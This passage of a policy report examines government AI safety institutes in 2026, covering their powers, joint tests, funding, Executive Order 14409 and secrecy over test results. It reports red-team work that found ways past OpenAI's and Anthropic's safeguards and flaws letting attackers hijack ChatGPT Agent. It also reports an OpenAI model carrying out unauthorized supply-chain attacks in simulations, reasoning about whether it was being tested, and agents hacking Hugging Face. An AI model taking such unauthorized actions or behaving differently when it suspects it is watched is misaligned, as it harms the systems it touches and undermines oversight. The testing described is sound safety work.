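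The government has not yet formally responded to the committee's November report. Governments normally take about two months, so a full response may not come before January 2027. Burnham's principle of independent checks, which he said might involve experts embedded in the companies, overlaps with the committee's proposals. Byrne told him that the principles echoed much of the report.

A practical difficulty with giving UK AISI legal powers is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Britain could make access to a model a condition of selling it in the country, but developers might delay their British releases instead. They might also share less than they do now if anything they showed the institute could be used against them. I think the second risk is easy to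 exaggerate, since companies also have commercial reasons to want a respected tester's opinion, but the institute would have to give up some of its informality.

### The EU AI Office can insist

The EU used access to its market as leverage. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, represents the EU in the International Network but is also a regulator. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Office does this work on its behalf.

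The Office normally starts by asking a developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is following the law, or if the Office is investigating a large-scale risk from one of the most capable models, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

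The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is grounds for a fine.

These powers mean that test results may be challenged in court. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 75% on a 200-question test of a dangerous skill, and a new model scores 78%. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the model could easily score below 75% on similar questions. UK AISI could report this result to a minister as a warning. If the Commission fined the developer on the same evidence, the developer could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice and would cite the margin of error.

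The developer would also want to see the test questions, which institutes often keep secret. A company accused of breaking the law has a right to defend itself, which is hard to do without knowing what the test contained. The Office therefore has a greater need than UK AISI for methods that outsiders have already examined and accepted. The AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardized, up-to-date methods.

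The Office's legal power is less of an advantage before a model reaches the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development at that stage, so it is less clear how far the Office can insist on seeing the model. UK AISI often sees models before release, but only because developers agree.

### Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. That September it published a guide for organizations that develop or provide AI systems, with ten aspects of safety to check, including privacy, robustness, fairness and the control of harmful output. A companion guide explains how to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is hard to tell who uses these guides, because a company that follows one has no particular reason to announce it. In October 2026 the institute tested GLM-5.3 and measured how much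 better the new model was at writing attack code, a more immediate concern for Japanese officials and companies.

Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, but much of the country's practical work with businesses comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation, which the agency created. In 2025 they ran a pilot that matched 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The pilot is unusually good evidence of use because the organizations submitted real applications for testing. It also explains why Singapore's institute has been so interested in testing whole applications, not only the models inside them.

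South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at a government-funded electronics research center. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, but the science ministry holds the enforcement powers. The institute and a Korean standards association tested a language model from Kakao, a large Korean internet company, and the ministry announced the results in December 2025. The test gave Kakao an outside assessment in Korean and gave the ministry some experience before the law took effect.

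Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It divides the research between CIFAR, a research organization that funds independent academics, and the National Research Council, which carries out projects chosen by the government. The Council gives departments a direct way to get a question studied. So far, other institutes have made the clearest use of the Canadian institute's work. Its paper on how much evaluators should disclose accompanied the Network's guide to testing.

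### Testing the same model in different countries

The International Network has also run joint tests, mainly to find out whether its members can compare results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024, using Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it invented information that wasn't in the text it was given.

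The second exercise, led by Singapore in 2025, covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. All ten members except the United States took part. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, along with attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Both people and a language model judged the replies.

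The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, but so did the reliability of the automatic judge, which makes the first finding harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful replies out of 200 in English and the same in Kiswahili. If the judge detects all 20 in English but only 12 in Kiswahili, the model will appear to be harmful 10% of the time in English and 6% in Kiswahili. A government might wrongly conclude that the model was safer for its Kiswahili speakers.

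Literal translation also caused problems. A translated request for someone's US Social Security number may mean little to a Kenyan reader, so the model's reply is weak evidence of how well it protects Kenyans' privacy. The participants recommended adapting prompts to local conditions, testing the instructions given to automatic judges, and writing clearer rules for human judges. But adapting prompts more makes it less certain that two countries are testing the same thing.

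A third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on problems with the methods than on the models' scores, which was wise because small choices of method matter even more for agents. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will report 30%. An institute that allows five and counts any success will report about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw both without the test conditions would probably think one institute had made a mistake.

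### The arrangements compared

| Body | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models | Main government users | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | By agreement | Prime minister, Cabinet Office, NCSC, security departments | Many model tests, trend reports, software |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access; Commission can fine | Legal reach before release is less clear | European Commission | Guidance for developers under the AI Act |
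| Japan | None | No legal right | Ministries and the agency that houses it | Guides, some model tests |
| Singapore | None | No legal right | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Testing methods, joint-test reports |
| South Korea | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the law | No legal right of its own | Science ministry | Research; some results through the ministry |
| Canada | None | No legal right | Innovation department | Research, papers on methods |

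## Do developers, lawmakers and standards bodies use the institutes' work?

An institute's work can help government departments that have never read it. Agencies mostly buy the same models as everyone else, so when a developer fixes a weakness that an institute found, every agency using the product benefits. UK AISI says its work with developers is meant to inform governments about risks and to help the companies secure their systems. Written guidance can also reach agencies through their suppliers, if a law, contract or industry standard gives those suppliers a reason to follow it.

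### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. That July, the US institute tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, these would have allowed a skilled attacker to take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

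The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is good evidence that the institute's work caused the fix, because OpenAI is unlikely to have fixed the same flaws that day by coincidence.

From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by trying to defeat the protections on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led the company to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, and retrain its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI tested the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them.

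By the end of testing, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find methods that defeated all of them, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing. OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers and shown them unreleased safeguards, so the number of weaknesses they found is a poor guide to how many an outsider would find.

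Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found individually, but after one discovery it restructured the safeguards to deal with a whole class of attacks. A company is less likely to restructure its safeguards just to please a tester, since that takes much more work than a patch.

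The two companies published these accounts on the same day, and they had an interest in appearing cooperative. NIST then cited the posts as evidence of "concrete security improvements", so the institute's public record of its influence depends partly on what the companies chose to report. Neither company says how many findings led to no change. Other testers might eventually have found the same problems. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards. Still, finding a flaw a few months earlier is useful when millions of people are using the product.

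### Institute tests in developers' safety reports

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, which reports how they tested it and what risks they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes UK AISI's simulations of unauthorized supply-chain attacks. The model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

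UK AISI's published figure for such attacks was 29.2%, which probably reflects a different mix of scenarios or a different way of counting. The contrast within the card is more useful to an agency than any of the three percentages, because clearer instructions, which any agency can write, cut the rate by a factor of 30. But an agency running thousands of tasks could still expect some violations if real use resembled the simulation.

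OpenAI also included UK AISI's reasons to doubt the result in the card. The model often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI couldn't yet tell how much this affected the model's actions. An institute's caveats can disappear when others repeat its findings, as some did in coverage of the letter to Burnham.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day it published the card. In the part of the card about UK AISI's tests, OpenAI mentions no change to the model or its safeguards in response. It did introduce a system that watches for unauthorized actions and can pause a conversation, which addresses the same kind of behavior, but it attributes the system to its own experience using the model internally. OpenAI had also paused some of the model's training for two weeks, but that was to tighten security after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

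Anthropic also reports some institute tests, though the institutes are only one of its sources of outside evidence. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports UK AISI's cyber range results alongside five of its own capability evaluations. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it cites METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to support its conclusion about automated AI research.

Developers don't treat an institute's test as a condition of release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only the US government would conduct such reviews. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let US officials check new models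 before British testers did.

The British government announced on October 12 that UK AISI would keep its early access to AI models. Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but warned against assuming that any arrangement was permanent (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra the next month.

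No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed a release because of an institute's findings. Some may still have done so, since a company can fix a problem before it announces a release date. The public record does show that in 2025 institute testing changed the safeguards on products that were about to be released or already in use.

Readers of a system card also see only the outside findings that the developer chose to include. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how transparent and verifiable such reports are. (CAISS is a Norwegian research center, unrelated to the similarly named US institute.) When an institute publishes its own results, as UK AISI often does, readers can compare them with the company's version.

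### A NIST document in Texas law

Few laws refer to the institutes' testing methods by name, but some refer to NIST's older guidance. One is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as discriminating unlawfully or encouraging people to harm themselves. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $200,000 for each violation that a company can't fix.

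A company has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile. NIST published the profile in 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lists risks of systems that produce text, images and other content, and suggests actions to manage them, including many kinds of testing.

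The Texas law doesn't require anyone to follow the profile, but a company that ignores it may lose a legal defense. Companies' lawyers therefore have a reason to keep records of which suggestions were followed. The law also accepts other recognized risk frameworks, so a company can have the same protection without using NIST's work. Courts would have to decide how much of the profile's long list of suggestions a company must follow to comply "substantially".

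Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the conditions of the defense by revising the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature. In its 2025 action plan, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework. If NIST made similar cuts to the profile, companies in Texas might have to do less to qualify for the defense.

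California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is less specific. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't specify which standards. They must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, so the law may now be the reason some system cards include information about outside testing. Developers can choose evaluators other than the institutes.

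The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the institutes' work on methods. Signing its safety chapter is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognized way to show the AI Office that it complies with the AI Act. Developers who sign promise to carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of the most capable models. That phrase doesn't name any institute's guide, but if the Office and a developer disagreed about what counts as state of the art, the International Network's guide would be useful evidence because government bodies from several continents helped to write it. In such a dispute, a developer would have trouble defending an evaluation in which it tuned its prompts on the same questions it used for the final score.

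OpenAI wants Congress to give the US institute a bigger role. Its proposal for federal legislation calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, and for this work to strengthen the institute. It also wants a single national system based on existing state laws. That would spare OpenAI from following many different state rules, so the proposal is only partly a judgment on the institute's work.

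### How guidance becomes an international standard

NIST can't turn one of its guides into an international standard by itself. The main route for AI is a committee called SC 42, which belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Countries take part through national bodies, and the American one is the American National Standards Institute, a private nonprofit. NIST staff prepare the US position together with company employees and academics.

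Someone proposes an ISO standard, and the member countries vote on whether to start work. Experts then write a draft, which can include text from a NIST document. The committee comments on successive versions, the member countries vote on the result, and ISO publishes it. Other countries can change or reject the American text at any stage, so the final standard may share only some ideas with the NIST document.

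ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. NIST's encryption method AES took about that long or slightly longer to go from a federal standard in 2001 to part of an ISO standard in 2005. If a committee had begun turning AI 800-2 into a standard on the day NIST released the draft, the standard would probably arrive in early 2029. By then, the draft's advice about particular settings would probably be out of date.

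In 2025 NIST began a pilot called Zero Drafts to try to shorten the standards process. NIST collects views early and writes a preliminary text that a standards body can use as a starting point. This could save time on the first draft, though not on the later votes.

An international standard can be worth the wait because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A foreign regulator can therefore ignore AI 800-2 more easily than an ISO standard with the same content. Pursuing an ISO standard fits the US institute's task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation, but the standard's influence on regulation also gives other countries reason to argue over its text.

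Once a standard exists, companies still need a way to show that they meet it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announces that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical assessments. An agency could then ask a supplier for an assessment result instead of judging whether the supplier had followed a long document. But developers would help design the assessments of their own products, so the agency would want to know who else was involved.

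### Following one guide from draft to effect

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) proposes a way to find out whether people follow a standard and whether it does any good, which publication alone doesn't show. Lane is an economist and professor emerita at New York University, and NIST published the report in January 2026 without necessarily endorsing it. The approach uses a "theory of change", a step-by-step account of how a project is supposed to achieve its aims. Resources support activities that produce a document. If people adopt the document, their behavior should change in a way that serves the final goals, such as more innovation or better-founded trust in AI.

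A standard has no effect unless people use it. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* quotes Lane's warning that a call for standards will produce many of them, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted". Lane suggests measuring adoption through downloads, citations, surveys, and checks of whether published work follows the advice. A regulation that refers to the standard is also a sign of adoption. If few people adopt a standard, NIST would want to know whether the rest hadn't heard of it or had found it unsuitable, since better publicity solves only the first problem.

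The approach is common in fields such as development economics, but according to Lane nobody has yet applied it to standards. AI 800-2 isn't a standard in the formal sense, because no standards body has approved it, but the same steps apply. They also apply to the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, where the evidence goes a little further:

| Step | AI 800-2 | ChatGPT Agent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff time, testing experience, measurement research | Security and AI experts, early access from OpenAI |
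| Activity | Drafting and a 60-day consultation | Attacks on the released product |
| Output | A public draft | A private report to OpenAI |
| Adoption | The International Network refers readers to it; the housing alliance tried it; no count of other users | OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day |
| Effect | No public evidence | The attack no longer works; no estimate of harm prevented |

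There is little evidence that organizations have adopted AI 800-2. The Network's references to the draft show that other institutes value it, and the housing alliance's trial shows that at least one outside group could use it. There is no evidence that the draft has helped evaluators produce better results, or that a buyer has chosen a better model because of those results.

To measure a standard's effect, Lane would compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose 30% of the evaluation reports from a group of companies included error bars before the companies adopted AI 800-2, and 60% did a year later. If the share at companies that didn't adopt it rose from 20% to 35% over the same year, 15 points of the first group's 30-point increase probably reflect a general improvement. The best estimate of the guide's effect is the remaining 15 points.

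Even that estimate could be too high. Companies that choose to follow NIST's advice may be the ones that had just hired statisticians, and would have improved faster anyway. A similar difficulty arises with the GPT-6 Astra card, in which OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for some safety tests. When the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI warned that the model might have remembered old vulnerabilities, and built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Both practices fit the institutes' advice. But scientists used confidence intervals long before NIST wrote about AI, and developers have worried for years about test material appearing in training data, so the card isn't evidence that OpenAI followed AI 800-2.

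A full study can be expensive. Lane cites an example from another field, a proposal to spend $5 million a year evaluating a six-year, $2.6 billion program of shared AI research resources, or just over 1% of the budget. The final benefits may also take a long time to appear. In agricultural research, investments most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off.

Measuring adoption would be quicker and cheaper. Lane recommends collecting data before a standard comes out. NIST released AI 800-2 ten months ago, but developers' old system cards are still available, and most are dated, so they could supply the earlier data. A researcher could check a sample of cards from before and after January 2026 for error bars, human comparison scores and results on individual questions, then ask the companies why they made any changes.

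## What limits the US institute's money, access and independence?

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US institute's regular budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. A study as large as the one in Lane's example, at $5 million a year, would use half of the $10 million. The institute sees unreleased models only when developers agree, and in June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of models.

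### How much money does it have?

Published figures for 2026 range from $10 million to $55 million because they count different things. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the institute for the fiscal year that ended in September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) gives the larger figure, which covers all of NIST's dedicated AI money. It assigns $10 million to the institute and $45 million to AI research, but its description of that research mentions the institute under its old name, so the division may not be exact. NIST's whole budget was $1.85 billion, of which the institute's share was about half of 1%. NIST also planned to spend up to $70 million over five years on an institute for AI in manufacturing, or as much as $14 million a year,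 which is more than Congress gives the institute that tests frontier models.

The institute had more to spend than its appropriation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts the total at about $15 million for the year. The extra money comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology and provided $10 million over two years. Transformer says UK AISI's budget is almost six times as large as the American one, while AP says eight times. The two comparisons are roughly consistent if AP left out the modernization money, because eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

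The institute's appropriation is no bigger than it was at the start. Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million for the institute in 2024 and turned down a request from Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, for another $10 million. The institute's money from the Technology Modernization Fund will run out, whether it is a one-time grant, as Stevens calls it in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, or a loan, as Transformer calls it.

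Suppose a researcher costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space. Thirty researchers would cost $9 million, leaving $1 million of the appropriation for everything else. That would cover a lot of routine testing, since UK AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network cost about $2,000 at the median price. New tests can cost more, because UK AISI needed five months to build that network and a laboratory uplift trial may need hundreds of volunteers. A small budget therefore limits the institute most where existing tests have become too easy and it needs new ones.

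### Staff and directors

NIST doesn't appear to publish a headcount for the institute. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, and the British minister said it had more than a hundred technical experts, so the American institute probably has a few dozen people. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and Transformer reports that the team is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. AP reports that some staff have left but doesn't give a number.

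The institute's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April, the institute hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its head, but the White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on July 20 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

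Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting director since then. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports in an August 13 letter to the commerce secretary that a nomination was still several weeks away. There was no permanent director by November 8. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to defend a small office against larger agencies. Burns's removal may also discourage other candidates from the AI companies, where many of the best-qualified people work.

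### What developers can withhold

Because access is voluntary, the developer decides which version of a model to hand over and how long the testers have before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier company.

Developers may share less if they fear what the government will do next. In June 2026, the administration effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before they returned, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The institute seems to have tested the model a few days earlier. Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which resulted from a struggle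 among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

Even if the institute's results played no part in the mandatory export controls, another developer might still conclude that voluntarily showing a model to the government is risky. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to consider how actions like these controls affect companies' cooperation.

Developers also have to trust the government to keep their models secure. Several federal officials have publicly questioned early access because it could attract foreign spies, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. In May, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, its web page about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's sources said in July that the institute was still testing frontier models, and the page's removal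 doesn't show that the agreements ended.

The US institute's tests may be less useful to developers than those of UK AISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US institute. This is modest evidence, since developers choose what to include and the US institute may report sensitive findings privately. In 2025, both companies credited the US institute with finding serious flaws.

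### What Executive Order 14409 does

On June 2, 2026, Trump gave security agencies the lead in judging the most capable models' cyber abilities. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, sets out the process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities.
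2. They work out the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting other officials.
3. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
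5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The agencies had 60 days to set up the process. Trump ruled out using the section to require a license, so a developer can skip the process and still release its model.

In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may happen well before its public release. Many news reports describe them as a period before public release. The review could therefore start earlier than those reports suggest, but it would not last longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

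Thirty days is enough for many automated tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest network took less than two days. Thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial with volunteers, but the order doesn't require one because only cyber abilities count toward the threshold. So the order wouldn't cover a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking.

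The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. (The order's phrase "such a determination" might refer only to the threshold, but the federation's reading is the natural one.) The number of attempts a model gets in a test can change the result, and nobody outside the process can tell how many the NSA makes. Suppose the NSA covers any model that breaks into a network in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60% will fall short about 17% of the time if it gets ten attempts, but less than 2% of the time if it gets 100.

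The order doesn't mention the institute. The lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gizmodo. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear who should carry out technical tasks such as benchmarking. The order relies on existing appropriations, so it brings the institute no new money.

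The institute still has its own agreements with developers and its methods, and it still works on biology, chemistry, agents and Chinese models. It may also do some of the cyber testing. In October, Reuters reported that the institute had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but did not say what the role was.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said the voluntary framework was complete by the August 1 deadline. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official declined to say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, White House staff went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

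Trump classified the cyber benchmarking but not the framework. The official replied that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything unclassified. That is true, and the order doesn't require publication, but neither fact is a reason to keep this document private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

The secrecy is hardest on companies that weren't part of the discussions. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that they could face a complicated choice about whether to join because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Critics in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. If two companies finish similar models in the same month, the one that knows the rules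 can schedule time for the review, while the other may learn about them too late to avoid a delay.

Axios couldn't establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. This matters to UK AISI because it wants early access to the same models.

If a model passes the review and then causes harm, outsiders also won't know whether the rules were bad or the agencies applied them badly. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes a similar criticism.

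The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, tried to get the documents through the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on the lawsuit on September 3. A week later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. NIST, by contrast, gave the public 60 days to comment on a draft of voluntary guidance about benchmarks.

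### What did the institute stop publishing?

On June 9, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

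AP wrote in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad. After June 9, NIST or the institute published or announced at least the following:

- a summary of the assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (July 17);
- the joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with UK AISI (July 23);
- a new program for grading models on secret data (July);
- the TEVV-Athlon framework for assessing AI's real-world effects (August);
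- an item on GLM-5.3 (after the model's release in August);
- practices for handling incidents during training and testing, with the NSA and CISA (October);
- the draft on measuring uplift (November).

The pause in reports on Chinese models therefore lasted less than six weeks. The institute hasn't published a report on an American frontier model since the order, but it had already stopped publishing them after the joint reports with the UK in late 2024. The instruction may have made this existing practice mandatory.

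The institute stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda like those in the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation. Khanna wrote in August that the latest evaluations of Chinese models left them out, although the White House had told the institute in its action plan to publish them "as appropriate". Khanna also asked whether the institute would test for propaganda in future. It isn't clear whether the institute had stopped running the tests as well.

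Members of both parties objected to the halt. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on June 26, earlier than the August date AP gives for Congress's questions. He asked it to let the institute publish "to the extent possible", arguing that public findings help researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

### Which results should stay secret?

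There is a strong case for keeping some material secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and if the model is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train models on the test tasks and prevents them from aiming just below a threshold. Companies may share more if they expect confidentiality. Budd accepts that foreign governments might steal American technology or tamper with it, and praises the NSA's expertise in dealing with these threats.

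These arguments are weaker for scores. UK AISI could announce GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on its hardest network without publishing a route through it. Attackers can read that announcement even if the American government withholds its own scores. An American score could still reveal something new if it covered an ability that no one else had tested, such as skill at attacking a particular weapons system. For most hacking skills, keeping the score secret mainly deprives hospitals, utilities and software companies of a warning from their own government.

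Published results are also easier to correct. Outsiders could notice the mismatch between GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores only because the institutes had published both.

Secrecy is hardest to justify for procedures. An attacker would gain very little from knowing how a company asks for a ruling or what a hospital must do to qualify as a trusted partner. If parts of the rules reveal something about the classified threshold, the White House could remove those passages and publish the rest.

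### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two to help manage the institute. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI policy. The institute has only a few dozen staff, so it would be a large loss if the three officials stopped supervising the testing.

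In November, AP reported a looser arrangement, in which a White House office had asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. AP's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. The two news reports may describe the same change.

Critics told AP that the White House could politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and might alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others thought the institute would gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. The institute was already weak at Commerce, where it had little say in the decision on Anthropic's models, so access to the president's advisers could make its results more useful.

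The critics have the better case for now. The White House had already removed one director within days, and one of the two officials in the new reporting line had helped stop the public reports. No one has announced extra money as a result of the move.

UK AISI also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, and it kept publishing results that its government and the developers might have preferred to keep private. That suggests the US institute's distance from the White House matters less than who can change or block its findings. An informal arrangement makes it hard to find out who has that power, because there may be no written record of who approves reports. If a test of an American model went badly, the public might not learn that it took place.

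### Would a law protect the institute?

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give the institute a legal foundation and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, a week after its introduction. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action, and the bill does not appear to have become law. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

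The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Even the full amount would be only a third more than the $15 million the institute had in 2026. According to Transformer, some members wanted more, but a House rule capped the figure at $20 million. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, has said the institute probably needs close to $100 million a year, and Kratsios agreed in January that it would benefit from more resources, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports.

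A statute would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the institute, which could help it recruit. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also recommends that Congress authorize the institute and protect its mission from political turnover, so the idea has support from the president's allies as well as Democrats.

But writing the institute into law wouldn't by itself have kept the White House from removing Burns, stopping the reports and ignoring the test results on Anthropic's models in 2026. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit the reasons for dismissing a director, or require the institute to publish its results unless it gives a reason in writing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, with the bill's money, the institute could do roughly what it does now "but maybe a little bit better".

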